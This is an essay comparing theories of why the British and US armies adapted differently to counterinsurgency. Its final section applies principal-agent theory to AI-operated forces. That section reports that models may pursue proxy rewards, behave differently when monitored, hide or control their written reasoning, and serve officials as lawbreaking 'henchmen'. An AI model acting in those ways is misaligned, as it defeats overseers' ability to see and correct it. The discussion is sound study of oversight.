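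General Sir George Erskine took command in June 1953. According to Long, he asked for copies of the army's Malayan manual almost as soon as he arrived. Committees like those in Malaya brought administrators, police and soldiers together. Erskine banned the bounties that some units paid soldiers for killing Africans, and he dismissed a brigade commander who had tolerated abuse. He carried a letter in his glasses case that allowed him to declare martial law, and he toyed with the case when meetings became difficult.

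He never had more than six British and six African battalions. Frank Kitson, a captain with no training in intelligence, formed small "pseudo-gangs" of former rebels and loyal Africans who posed as active rebels to find the real ones. The army's single artillery battery fired about 24,000 rounds during the whole emergency, roughly what the US Army fired in 19 days of Operation Malheur. The British were much less restrained in other ways. In 1954 they detained more than 20,000 people in a sweep of Nairobi, and they moved hundreds of thousands of Kikuyu into fortified villages.

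Long finds that London did almost nothing to direct these operations beyond approving Erskine's appointment, so he counts Kenya as evidence for the cultural explanation and against civilian intervention. Avant could answer that officers already knew what the cabinet would want. But no minister seems to have asked the army for a change it disliked, so Kenya doesn't test her theory. It does show that British officers could arrive at these methods without civilian pressure.

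Malaya is a better test of the two explanations, and it supports Avant's, because the army's early sweeps are hard to reconcile with a long-standing small-war culture. Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply that the army returned to its older methods under Briggs. That may be true, but the high commissioner still had to ask for the change.

### Did voters prefer firepower?

Jonathan Caverley's *The Myth of Military Myopia* (2010) argues that the US Army relied on firepower in Vietnam because civilian leaders in the Johnson administration wanted it to. In his account, they knew firepower worked badly against guerrillas, but they also knew that voters would rather spend money than lose soldiers. If he is right, the Army was obeying civilian leaders, and there was little disobedience for divided control to explain.

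His theory starts from the fact that richer people pay most of the taxes. In the United States in 2005, the richest fifth of the population paid 69 percent of federal taxes and the middle fifth paid 9 percent. A middle-income voter therefore pays a small share of the cost of bombs and shells, but her family may bear a full share of the risk when a war needs more soldiers.

Suppose three families earn 20, 40 and 140. The government can fight a war with firepower that costs 30, paid for by a flat tax, so the middle family pays 6. Or it can fight with soldiers, which would expose each family to danger and lost time equivalent to losing 10. The middle family values victory at 20. The government would win 60 percent of the time with soldiers and 45 percent with firepower.

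To this family, a war fought by soldiers is worth 12 − 10, or 2, and a war fought with firepower is worth 9 − 6, or 3. It therefore prefers firepower, even though firepower is more likely to fail. If the family had to pay a third of the money, the war with firepower would be worth 9 − 10, or −1, and it would prefer soldiers. Caverley calls the family's preference for firepower moral hazard, like that of a driver who parks on the street because he has theft insurance. Moral hazard could also explain why a democracy gets into wars that it then fights badly.

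### What Johnson's officials wrote

The polls give Caverley some support. In July 1967, 31 percent of Americans said that casualties or killing troubled them most about the war, and only 7 percent named its rising cost. That spring, 60 percent favoured a military barrier across the routes into South Vietnam and 18 percent opposed it. The evidence linking opinion to income is weaker. Richer people were less keen on replacing the existing draft with a lottery, as his theory would suggest, but the effect falls just short of conventional statistical significance. He cites no poll on whether American troops should guard villages.

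His documents are better evidence. McNamara told a reporter early in the war that the American approach was "expensive in dollars, but cheap in life." In late 1966 he told General Westmoreland that he would approve anything needed to substitute South Vietnamese manpower and American money for American lives. McNamara also championed the barrier, which he expected to cost $1 billion to build and $800 million a year to run. When the Joint Chiefs delayed, he shouted that they should get on with it because it was only money.

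Caverley's most important cases are proposals to use more American troops for pacification. In August 1966 Westmoreland suggested assigning a significant number of battalions to this work. Maxwell Taylor, by then advising Johnson, warned that casualties would rise and that Westmoreland could then justify asking for almost any number of troops. A handwritten note records Johnson's instruction to send Westmoreland something "so that he will not assume that we have approved."

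In late 1966 the American ambassador in Saigon, Henry Cabot Lodge, also asked for more American troops to help with pacification. Washington replied that there should be "no thought of U.S. taking on substantial share of pacification." Secretary of State Dean Rusk later told Lodge that this decision was final and came from the highest level.

The next spring Westmoreland asked for 200,000 more soldiers. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, advised against the request partly because Westmoreland meant to use some of them to free Marines for pacification, which McNaughton called a "less essential mission". McNamara agreed with McNaughton.

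McNaughton also suggested saving troops by having the Marines stop their work in the villages. Pentagon analysts had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the Marines who served in Combined Action Platoons would be wounded, and that 16 to 18 percent would die. They also thought a large expansion of the program would need 279,000 more South Vietnamese militiamen.

These documents reverse the usual comparison. If the civilians wanted large-unit operations and few American casualties, then by Avant's definition the Army, not the Marines, was the responsive service in Vietnam.

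### McAllister's objection and Caverley's reply

The political scientist James McAllister answered that the record doesn't support this. He argued that Johnson's civilian officials never told the Army how to fight the ground war inside South Vietnam, and that Westmoreland did not want to shift his effort from search and destroy to pacification. Civilians and generals agreed that counterinsurgency was a job for the South Vietnamese. McAllister also thought that public opinion only weakly constrained Johnson's decisions in the years that mattered most.

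In his reply, *Explaining U.S. Military Strategy in Vietnam*, Caverley (2011) said that his theory predicts agreement between civilians and generals. A president who wants a firepower-heavy war can appoint and support a general who believes in one, and then doesn't need to order him to fight that way. The rare disagreements are therefore the real test of the theory, and in those cases the administration refused officials' proposals to use more American troops for pacification.

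This reply is fair as far as it goes, but it has the same weakness as Avant's argument about after-the-fact control, since both treat silence as well as agreement as support. The refusals of 1966 and 1967 are much harder to explain away. McAllister seems right that they don't amount to a design for the ground war, but they made clear to Westmoreland what he would not get.

It makes little difference to Avant's argument whether Caverley or McAllister is right. If Caverley is right, the Army followed civilian wishes after 1965, and if McAllister is, civilians had no different wishes for the Army to resist. Caverley thanks Nagl, the leading critic of the Army's culture, for the simplest explanation of why Johnson left Westmoreland alone, which is that the general was doing what the president wanted.

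Caverley's evidence comes mainly from Johnson's presidency, though, so it does not address Kennedy's demands or the Army's slow response to them. It also cannot show how the Army would have reacted if Johnson had ordered it to guard villages, because he never did.

His theory also does not easily explain Britain, where middle-income voters should have wanted firepower too. British governments sent conscripts on foot patrols in Malaya and Kenya and gave them little artillery. One possible explanation is that much of the manpower came from colonial police, African battalions and local guards, who had no vote in British elections. If so, colonial rule helped the British Army again, this time by supplying manpower that placed very little burden on British voters.

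### Where does an army's culture come from?

Avant's strongest answer to Long is that civilian institutions are among the causes of military culture. Officers learn which work brings promotion and teach their successors that this work is what soldiering is about. After a few decades, officers no longer remember that this view grew out of what got people promoted.

On this view, it matters who supervised each army while it became a profession. In the 25 years after the Civil War, the US Army spent much of its time fighting Native Americans in small, scattered campaigns, but its schools prepared officers for another war between mass armies. Long would say that the Civil War made the deeper impression. Avant would ask why nobody stopped the officers from neglecting the wars they were fighting. Her theory suggests that a divided government left them free to choose which kind of war to prepare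 for, while British cabinets kept sending officers to India and Africa and rewarding those who did well there.

The Marines are the obvious difficulty. They became a profession under the same Constitution and came out with nearly the opposite culture.

The argument could still hold if the Marines answered to something close to a single principal in their formative wars. Presidents sent them to Haiti and Nicaragua largely on their own initiative, and the Marines' *Small Wars Manual* of 1940, which Caverley quotes, defines a small war as one "undertaken under executive authority". This explanation is speculative, and Congress did investigate the occupation of Haiti in the early 1920s. Accepting this explanation would also make the theory even harder to refute.

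Long's shorter cases don't settle whether political institutions or army culture caused the difference. The Pakistani Army grew out of Britain's Indian army, but its first war was a conventional one against India. When it moved against militants in and around the Swat valley in 2009, it used large units and heavy firepower, and more than two million people fled. This suggests that culture mattered more than British origins, but the theory is about armies that obey elected governments, and Pakistan's army has repeatedly taken power from civilians. Canada's army resembles Britain's, but Canada also has a British-style parliament, so either culture or institutions could explain the resemblance.

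### What evidence would separate culture from institutions?

The most useful evidence would come from rewarding officers for something they did not already want to do. Suppose a secretary of defense made success in pacification the surest route to becoming a general. If colonels kept running large sweeps for years while their careers suffered, that would suggest culture was the cause. If they switched quickly, even while complaining that pacification wasn't real soldiering, that would suggest the cause was incentives, which civilians can change. McNamara's success with helicopters looks like the second result, but many Army aviators already believed in helicopters.

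The Army came close to such a test after 1968, but it rewarded officers who resisted change. Long describes Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, complaining that his subordinates would not change how they fought. One of them was Julian Ewell, whose division claimed 10,899 enemy dead in a six-month operation in the crowded Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons. When Ewell heard what Abrams wanted, he allegedly protested that he had made his career by going "180 degrees counter to orders such as this." Abrams praised him and promoted him to a larger command.

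Long treats the episode as proof of how strong the Army's culture was. But it supports Avant's account at least as well, since any ambitious colonel could see that Ewell had been promoted. The two accounts are hard to tell apart here because the men who decided promotions had grown up in the Army's culture themselves. To show that divided government explains Ewell's promotion, a historian would need evidence that civilians wanted to stop such promotions but held back for fear of Congress.

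A country that changed its constitution while keeping its army would offer another test. France did this in 1958, when it moved from a weak parliamentary system to a strong presidency during its war in Algeria. But French officers in Algiers helped bring about the change, so it can't be treated as an outside shock to the army.

Without cases like these, Avant's three wars prove little. If each outcome were a coin toss, two British successes and one American failure would occur one time in eight. Three wars can show that her mechanism is possible, but not how much of the difference between the two armies came from their governments. One clear exception can refute the claim that armies with divided principals never adapt, and the US Army's conduct in the Philippines is arguably such an exception.

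Larger collections of wars exist, but they don't measure military responsiveness. Caverley uses one that records who won foreign campaigns against insurgents from 1808 to 2002. Democracies won 47 percent of the time and other governments 58 percent. A proper test of Avant's theory would require finding out, for each war in such a collection, whether civilians asked the army to change and how long it took to do so.

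## Did the theory hold up in the Balkans, Iraq and Afghanistan?

When Avant's book appeared in 1994, the United States was sending troops into new peripheral conflicts. President George H. W. Bush had sent about 25,000 to Somalia in December 1992 to protect food deliveries during a famine. Bill Clinton sent about 20,000 to Haiti in September 1994 to restore an elected president, and about as many to Bosnia at the end of 1995 to keep the peace after a civil war. Many senior officers disliked these missions, and some scholars warned of a crisis in which generals were directing decisions that belonged to politicians.

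Avant disagreed in her essay in Davis's collection, arguing that the generals were hesitating because the president and Congress had not agreed on whether such conflicts mattered. Military advice tended to become public only when Congress had publicly broken with the president, and it did not always support the same side. When members of Congress set conditions for an intervention, the generals pressed for clear, achievable goals that would meet them, which is the caution she predicts under divided control. She also denied that military advice had driven policy. In her account, civilians at first stayed out of Bosnia mainly because they worried about allies and domestic politics, and they later used force there and in Haiti despite the military's reservations.

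Her essay only sketches these cases, and officers had their own reasons to hold back. In the same collection, Don Snider, a West Point professor, says the services saw peacekeeping as a distraction from fighting wars and a drain on money they needed for new weapons. But he adds that Congress was clearly telling them to buy the big items for traditional war. An officer who neglected peacekeeping in 1995 therefore knew that the people who voted on his service's budget approved. This is firmer evidence than the circumstantial case that Congress protected the Army's neglect of counterinsurgency under Kennedy.

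Officers also went to Congress for help. Stevenson, who worked for four senators over more than two decades, recalls hearing officers complain about their civilian superiors and often ask the senator to intervene. In *Bargaining with the Military*, Payne (2023) describes how Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, resisted Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Powell talked privately with Senator Sam Nunn and encouraged retired officers to speak out, and Clinton accepted a compromise. Nunn chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and belonged to Clinton's party, so generals can use Congress this way even when the president's party controls it. The dispute was about who could serve, though, and had little to do with how the Army fought.

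### Do civilians have a right to be wrong?

Avant thought military hesitation could be useful when civilians had not reached a consensus. Vietnam had shown how damaging it was to start a war that the country would not support to the end. If wary generals make a president reconsider committing troops without the backing of Congress or the public, they may keep him from adopting a policy he would later have to abandon.

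Her opponents replied that civilians have a right to be wrong. Voters choose politicians to make these decisions and can remove them for deciding badly, but they can't remove a general. An officer who stalls until he thinks a policy is wise has taken over a decision that voters gave to politicians. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) calls this right the principal norm of civil-military relations in democracies, although he concedes that it has strained officers' professionalism.

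The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest, because Avant defended cautious advice and never claimed that generals may disobey. But advice can itself be a way of resisting. A general who tells the White House that a mission needs 200,000 troops may be giving his honest estimate, or he may be inflating the number to discourage the mission.

Avant's two main points are also hard to reconcile. If military advice didn't drive policy in Somalia, Haiti or Bosnia, it can't have protected the country from many mistakes there. Bosnia is also a poor example of the benefits of waiting. About 100,000 people died in the war, including some 8,000 men and boys whom Bosnian Serb forces murdered at Srebrenica in July 1995. American troops lost almost nobody to hostile fire after they arrived that winter, but Snider notes that the military had got nearly everything it asked for in the peace negotiations,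 including a limited mission and broad permission to use force. Congress was still divided over the deployment, so a clear mission may reassure generals even when the president and Congress disagree.

### The US Army changes course in Iraq

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders planned to train Iraqi forces, hand the fighting over to them and leave. General George Casey, who took command in 2004, thought more American troops would bring temporary relief at best, because the underlying problem was the unsettled differences among Iraq's factions. By the spring of 2006, Iraq was close to civil war.

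In December 2006 the Army and the Marines published a new counterinsurgency manual, which told soldiers to put protecting civilians ahead of killing insurgents. Lieutenant General David Petraeus oversaw the work, and Conrad Crane, a historian who had written about the Army's efforts to forget Vietnam, led the writing team. Civilian officials had asked for something similar in November 2005, when a Pentagon directive gave stabilising foreign countries a priority comparable to combat. This was close to what Kennedy had wanted in 1962.

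The manual is weak evidence against Avant, because officers wrote it while Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. The change of strategy that followed is much better evidence. According to Payne, President George W. Bush told his national security adviser in the spring of 2006 that Casey's strategy wasn't working. But he kept praising Casey in public and let him try two more operations in Baghdad based on the same idea.

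Payne thinks Bush was afraid of a public break with his generals. In polls during the war, an average of 76 percent of Americans had high confidence in the military, and 40 percent in the presidency. The Joint Chiefs opposed sending more troops, and so did a dozen Democratic leaders in Congress, who wrote to Bush that summer asking him to start withdrawing by the end of the year. A general who made his doubts public would have given the opposition an argument just before an election.

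The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2006. Bush replaced his secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld, and in December he went to the Joint Chiefs' conference room to win them over. They worried mainly that a larger war would exhaust their forces, so he offered to enlarge the Army and the Marines, and the administration settled on adding 92,000 people over five years. On 10 January 2007 he announced that five more brigades, more than 20,000 troops, would go to Iraq, with Petraeus in command.

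In February the House voted 246 to 182 against the plan. In April both houses passed a war-funding bill with a timetable for withdrawal. Bush vetoed it, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. All five brigades had arrived by June. Soldiers moved from large bases to small outposts in Baghdad's neighbourhoods, and by the autumn the United States had about 170,000 troops in Iraq.

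The US Army changed how it fought within about six months, while the president and Congress were pushing for opposite policies. This is very close to one of the findings that should weaken Avant's theory. Her prediction that divided control makes policy slower and more expensive holds up better, since Bush waited more than half a year and then paid for the chiefs' consent. But the timing fits even that prediction poorly, because Bush deferred to Casey while his own party controlled Congress and overruled him after it lost control. Payne's explanation is that Bush had less to fear from voters after the midterms. This fits Avant's idea that politicians avoid confronting generals when doing so could lose them support, but here that risk depended more on the electoral calendar than on the Constitution.

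Feaver's *The Right to Be Right* (2011) argues that Bush needed both to overrule his commanders and to bargain with them. Following their advice would have meant sending no more troops to Iraq, but if he had simply ordered the increase, the generals might have revolted and destroyed what political support it had. Feaver saw the decision from the inside, as a member of Bush's National Security Council staff.

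The rewards for officers were mixed. Casey, who had opposed the new strategy, became the Army's chief of staff. But in late 2007 the Army brought Petraeus back from Baghdad to chair the board that chose its new brigadier generals. Earlier boards had passed over H. R. McMaster, a colonel known for his counterinsurgency campaign in the city of Tal Afar, but this one picked him. Ambitious officers could conclude that success in counterinsurgency would help them get promoted, which Kennedy had never given them reason to believe.

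### The British Army in Basra and Helmand

Britain sent about 46,000 service personnel to the invasion of Iraq and took responsibility for four south-eastern provinces, including the city of Basra. Tony Blair's Labour government had a secure Commons majority throughout. In July 2005 his ministers agreed in principle to hand over the four provinces to Iraqi control and to send a force to Helmand, in southern Afghanistan. The army would therefore have to leave Iraq in time to fight in Helmand.

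By 2006 Shia militias dominated much of Basra. In February 2007, six weeks after Bush announced his reinforcements, Blair said Britain would cut its force from 7,100 to 5,500. That September the last British troops in the city withdrew to the airport outside it, after a deal in which the British released prisoners and the main militia reduced its attacks. In March 2008 the Iraqi prime minister sent Iraqi troops to retake Basra, and they relied heavily on American help. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry later called it humiliating that a deal with a militia that had been attacking British soldiers had seemed the best option.

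The army ended up fighting a very different war in Helmand from the one ministers had described. In January 2006 the defence secretary, John Reid, announced a force of about 3,300 to support reconstruction. In April he said he would be happy if it left in three years without firing a shot. Within months, small groups of paratroopers were defending isolated towns in the north of the province against constant attack. The Afghan governor had asked for troops there, and the British commander had agreed. According to Auerswald and Saideman's chapter *NATO at War* (2014), Britain had 9,000 troops in Afghanistan by the end of 2009 and had lost 245. American Marines took over Sangin, the deadliest of the towns, in 2010.

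The British Army published a new counterinsurgency manual around the start of 2010, three years after the Americans published theirs. *The Changing of the Guard*, Diplomatic Courier's review of Simon Akam's history of the British Army since 2001, finds that the two armies changed in markedly similar ways and that both took far longer than they should have. Under Avant's theory, the British should have changed more easily than the Americans.

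The United States also dismissed commanders more readily than Britain, the opposite of what Avant would expect. Robert Gates, the American secretary of defense, removed General David McKiernan from command in Afghanistan in May 2009 because he wanted a different approach. President Obama dismissed McKiernan's successor, Stanley McChrystal, in June 2010, after a magazine quoted his staff mocking civilian officials. Neither dismissal caused anything like the uproar over MacArthur. Britain, where dismissal should be easy, removed no general over Basra or Helmand.

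British ministers also tolerated open dissent. In October 2006 General Sir Richard Dannatt, the head of the army, told a newspaper that British troops should leave Iraq soon because their presence was making security worse. Blair said he agreed with him. Dannatt had no separately elected legislature to protect him, but public sympathy was apparently enough protection. His remarks may have later kept him from getting the top job in the armed forces, which he never held.

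Obama had a similar experience while his own party controlled both houses of Congress. He had promised to withdraw combat troops from Iraq within 16 months but, according to Payne, accepted a 19-month plan that left 35,000 to 50,000 troops in place, partly because it showed that he listened to commanders. In one survey Payne cites, 83 percent of civilians thought that a president at war should basically follow his generals' advice, up from 67 percent in 1998. If public esteem gives generals this much leverage, they can have it under either the US or the British constitution.

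### Can the theory absorb these wars?

Avant's defenders could say that the British Army was responsive by her definition, even though things turned out badly for Basra. The government wanted to leave Iraq early and avoid sending reinforcements, and the army left early without them.

A reply like this makes the theory untestable if its defenders infer what ministers wanted from what the army did. For Basra, they can use the documentary record instead, because ministers agreed to the handover in July 2005, two years before the withdrawal to the airport, and the Iraq Inquiry published many of the relevant papers. But Dannatt's interview shows that the army's leaders wanted to leave too. When ministers and generals want the same thing, the outcome can't show who would have prevailed in a disagreement, so Basra neither supports the theory nor counts against it.

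Helmand is harder to reconcile with the theory, because ministers had asked for reconstruction and the army instead fought a series of sieges. Ministers then kept sending more troops and dismissed nobody, which a defender of the theory could take as endorsement of the fighting. But if approval after the event counts as proof that the army had correctly anticipated ministers' wishes, no British campaign could count against the theory. The simpler explanation is that the army had a good deal of freedom even though it answered to one civilian master, because that master wasn't watching closely or didn't know what to ask for.

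DeVore (2009), in *Armed forces, states and threats*, suggests why this might be normal in Britain by comparing it with France, where generals have repeatedly taken or tried to take power. French governments responded by building institutions that let civilians manage doctrine, weapons and operations in detail. British governments never faced a comparable threat, so they left the armed forces in charge of an area of their own. On this account, the British cabinet may control rather little in practice, even though it has the power to control everything. DeVore's account therefore gives less reason than Avant's to expect officers to anticipate what ministers want.

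In the American case, a defender of the theory could point out that the quarrel of 2007 was about whether to stay in Iraq, not how to fight there. The Senate confirmed Petraeus 81 to 0, three weeks before the House voted against the plan he was going to carry out. Members who wanted the troops home did not object to protecting Iraqi civilians in the meantime. So officers who disliked the new methods had little reason to expect Congress to protect them.

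This is a fair distinction, but it creates a problem for Avant's account of Vietnam, which rests on Congress's distrust of McNamara's methods and not on a disagreement over counterinsurgency. Bush and the Congress of 2007 distrusted each other far more, and the Army changed anyway. If distrust is enough to let an army resist change, Iraq counts against the theory, but if Congress must disagree with the president about doctrine, the theory no longer explains Vietnam.

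Other differences between 1962 and 2007 seem more important. Kennedy wanted the Army to prepare for a kind of war it was not yet fighting on a large scale, while Bush had an army that was visibly failing in one. Bush also had Petraeus and other officers who already believed in the new methods, and he put them in charge. This is how Posen thought civilians succeed, and it resembles McNamara's success with helicopters. It also fits Long's emphasis on what officers believe, though many of those beliefs had changed within three years of fighting in Iraq, which is fast for an army's culture.

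### How NATO governments controlled their troops

The wars in the Balkans and Afghanistan made soldiers in every allied army answer to a NATO commander as well as to their own government. In June 1999, at the end of the war over Kosovo, Russian troops seized the airport at Pristina. The NATO commander, the American general Wesley Clark, ordered British troops to block the runways. His British subordinate, General Sir Mike Jackson, refused, telling Clark that he would not start the Third World War for him. Clark appealed to the head of the British armed forces without success. Jackson could refuse because, as *NATO at War* explains, each national contingent had an officer who could veto NATO's orders on his government's behalf. Faced with two authorities, Jackson had appealed to the one that agreed with him, much as Avant expects American generals to do.

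In Afghanistan governments also restricted their troops in advance, through what NATO calls caveats. A caveat might forbid a contingent to leave its sector, attack first or operate at night. In 2006 a crowd attacked a Norwegian team in the north-western city of Meymana, and German troops could not rescue it because their government didn't allow them to leave their area. The British eventually sent help.

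In *Comparing Caveats*, Saideman and Auerswald tried to explain why some governments imposed more of these restrictions than others. They expected coalition governments to impose the most, because the least enthusiastic party can demand conditions in return for its consent. They compared 16 countries that had at least 500 troops in Afghanistan in 2009. Of the eight they classed as coalitions, only Denmark had loose restrictions. The other eight had presidents or single-party cabinets, and five of these, including the United States and Britain, had loose restrictions by the end of the period.

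Coalition governments restricted their troops more often than other governments did, but the pattern has several exceptions. Turkey is counted as a coalition, although one party had governed it since 2002. If Turkey is reclassified, six of the seven coalitions restricted their troops, as did four of the nine other governments. Saideman and Auerswald attribute the variation among those other governments to the decision-makers' past experience.

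Canada is their best example. In 2004 a Canadian general in Kabul sometimes waited a day or more for Ottawa to approve a risky operation. General Rick Hillier had found these rules so frustrating that he joked that "Canbat", NATO's shorthand for his Canadian battalion, should be "Can't bat". He became head of the Canadian forces in 2005, and soon commanders in Afghanistan only had to tell Ottawa what they were doing. Canada had minority governments at the time, which should have strengthened the opposition, but the opposition parties couldn't agree on restrictions, so the prime minister could leave the matter to Hillier.

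These findings support part of Avant's reasoning. When several politicians have to agree, they tend to bind the army in advance, as Moe and Caldwell argued about bureaucracies in general. But the findings also put Britain and the United States in the same group, because Saideman and Auerswald treat the president as deciding what deployed troops may do, with little influence from Congress. If they are right, divided control affects how an army prepares for war, through budgets and promotions, much more than how it fights once a president has sent it.

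A coalition cabinet also differs from a president and Congress in that its members argue among themselves and then issue a single set of orders. German troops who stayed in their sector were obeying Berlin exactly, and they had no rival authority there to appeal to. The number of people who must agree on an order may therefore matter less than whether the army can get a different order from someone else.

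However, someone has to enforce the rules. Roger Housen, a Belgian colonel in Kabul, needed an escort to collect heavy weapons from a dangerous valley, but Belgian rules forbade him to use Belgian troops. When his defence minister refused to make an exception, he used them anyway. Nobody in Brussels was checking, and he thought his superiors would find out only if someone died.

*NATO at War* also contrasts how two countries punished abuse. After Canadian soldiers beat a Somali teenager to death in 1993, two successive heads of the Canadian forces had to resign and the government disbanded the regiment. After American soldiers tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the Army demoted one brigadier general, and nobody above her received a formal penalty. Canada, the parliamentary country, punished more severely, as Avant would expect. But Canada was not fighting a major war in the 1990s and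 could more easily spare a regiment.

### What legislatures know about their armies

The comparison between Britain and America assumes that Parliament is a much weaker overseer than Congress. Research on other democracies suggests that Congress is the unusual one. Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald (2023), in *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated*, report that many legislatures lack the security clearances, staff or power to compel testimony they need to find out what their armed forces are doing. In Canada, even the members of the parliamentary defence committees had no clearances during the war in Afghanistan.

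The same scholars developed the argument in a book, *Overseen or Overlooked?* (Auerswald, Lagassé and Saideman, 2025), and devoted one part to whether parliaments on the British model are "ignorant and irrelevant". Vance (2026), in *Book Review*, notes that the book covers more than a dozen cases and finds legislatures short of motivation as well as capacity. Members of a governing party have little to gain from exposing their own ministers' failures, and few voters will reward them for studying how the army trains.

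This supports Avant's decision to treat Britain as having one civilian authority. It also strengthens the earlier objection about detection. Ministers still seem to have been poorly informed during the Helmand campaign, a century after Brodrick had to ask Kitchener for figures.

It also limits how much a larger comparison could achieve. If few legislatures can challenge the executive over military affairs, the United States may be almost the only major military power with divided principals in Avant's sense. Adding Canada, Australia or Germany would then only add countries without them. The most likely candidates for a second case are other presidential democracies, such as Brazil, Chile and South Korea, but their armies have all seized power within living memory, so their politicians have had to worry about whether the army would obey them at all.

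## What changes when the soldiers are AI systems?

The armies in all these wars consisted of people with opinions about how to fight and careers to protect. They could delay carrying out an order or complain about it to a senator. Avant's theory depends on these facts about officers as much as on constitutions. If AI systems did much of an army's planning, directing or fighting, the army would still answer to a president and Congress or to a cabinet, but some of the theory's assumptions about the army might no longer be true.

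Nobody appears to have published an application of Avant's theory to such a force, so the argument here is inferred from her assumptions. The closest published work is about civilian government. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ask whether six standard assumptions of principal-agent theory still hold when officials hand over work such as tax checks and immigration applications to AI. They think the theory still largely fits. For the military, Walton College's *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility* treats the US Army as a principal and its autonomous supply systems as agents.

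In both works, the agent has a single principal. Wuttke and colleagues list this among the six assumptions and think governments meet it, because policymakers and senior officials decide whether and how to adopt AI. Avant was interested in governments where the agent has more than one principal.

### Does the system have an aim of its own?

Officers in Avant's theory want power for themselves and their service. Wuttke and colleagues accept that AI systems have no intentions, but point out that a system's output can still differ from what a government wants because of biased training data, a design mistake or a badly defined goal. They treat this mismatch as the counterpart of shirking.

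An error is easier to fix than a preference, though. If a system misreads an instruction, a clearer one should help, while a general who dislikes an instruction will look for another way to avoid following it. For this comparison, a system has an aim of its own if it keeps working towards a result its principals didn't ask for, even as they try to correct it, whether or not it is conscious.

Training could give an AI system an aim its developers didn't intend. Developers reward a model for behaviour that scores well, but the score rarely measures exactly what they want. The model could learn to pursue the score itself, much as American commanders in Vietnam pursued body counts.

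Developers can't yet rule this out. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and that systems have misbehaved in recent incidents. But those incidents don't show that any current system has a settled preference about how freely an army should attack. Armies could end up with obedient systems or with systems that have their own aims, and Avant's theory has different consequences for each.

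### Promotion and dismissal

Nobody can promote an AI model to general. Training partly replaces promotion because it makes rewarded conduct more common, but most training happens before the system enters service. A developer can retrain a model and install the new version everywhere in far less time than it takes to convince a colonel that the rules for promotion have changed.

One economic argument against having two principals may also not apply to AI soldiers. In Dixit's model, a second principal weakens incentives only if the agent dislikes risk, and a machine need not dislike risk. Gailmard's problem remains, because overseers can leave the auditing to each other whether they are auditing people or machines.

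The British side of Avant's comparison also changes, because it relies on officers' fear of dismissal. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out that AI agents have no innate fear of punishment. It warns of "AI henchmen", agents loyal to an official and willing to break the law for him. Because a machine lacks that fear, a cabinet also can't count on it to anticipate the cabinet's wishes and has to specify them in advance, as divided governments tend to do with human agencies.

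Dismissal should become less politically risky for American presidents, since replacing a model doesn't mean firing a popular hero like MacArthur. Voters may care more about whether anyone is in control. In a survey experiment in Britain, Wuttke and colleagues described governments using AI for taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Stressing efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that AI decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge. Nobody knows whether people would react the same way to military uses. If they did, a politician would risk more by failing to correct an AI-operated force than by correcting it.

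Replacing a model is the closest equivalent to dismissing a general. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that states should be able to swap one model for another and not let suppliers' systems set the limits on operations. Wuttke and colleagues explain that replacement may get harder over time because a government loses the ability to take the work back as it lets its human experts go. Truman could replace MacArthur with Matthew Ridgway, who was already commanding troops in Korea, but a defence ministry that had lost most of its planners could only replace one model with another, which might have the same faults.

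### What can overseers see?

An AI system, unlike a company of soldiers on patrol, can log every message it receives and every action it takes. If logs make audits easy enough, each overseer will have reason to run its own instead of relying on the other's.

Reasons are harder to record than actions, which is partly why historians still argue about Westmoreland. Many AI systems write out their reasoning as they work, and developers have relied on this text to judge what a system is trying to do. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control over this text as reassuring. By November the company was less confident, and its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more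 intelligent, although the researchers could measure this only indirectly.

UK AISI came to a similar view from testing models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than expected, according to Taylor and colleagues. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the research, adds that models sometimes performed differently when they were monitored, and that AISI still considers monitoring useful.

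These findings don't mean that models disobey more often. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, notes that they may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor. But an overseer who sees only good behaviour can't easily tell an obedient system from one that behaves well only when it detects a monitor. Historians face a similar problem in judging the British Army's obedience when ministers dismiss nobody.

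UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In Avant's terms, an audit helps bind the agent in advance and an investigation is an after-the-fact check. Monitoring in use can block an action before it does harm, which civilians could never do with a patrol.

People can't do all of this monitoring themselves. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects that as armed forces give AI systems more tasks, from analyzing intelligence to choosing targets, humans will be unable to supervise everything and will have to trust the systems. Developers already use one AI system to monitor another. Relying on AI monitors weakens the case for a second overseer, which depends on the second catching violations that the first misses. If the legislature's monitor is a copy of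 the executive's, it may miss the same ones.

The legislature must also be able to read the logs. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee this kind of work, much of which is secret. If only the executive can read the logs, it could learn more about its forces than Johnson knew about Westmoreland's battalions. The legislature could know less than before, because it would no longer have soldiers writing to it.

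### Whose instructions count?

Like General Jackson at Pristina, language models have to choose between conflicting instructions, which can come from the company that made them, the business that deploys them, the person using them and the documents they read. Developers deal with this by ranking the sources, roughly as a chain of command does for a soldier. OpenAI's published Model Spec, for example, puts the company's own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those above the instructions of users.

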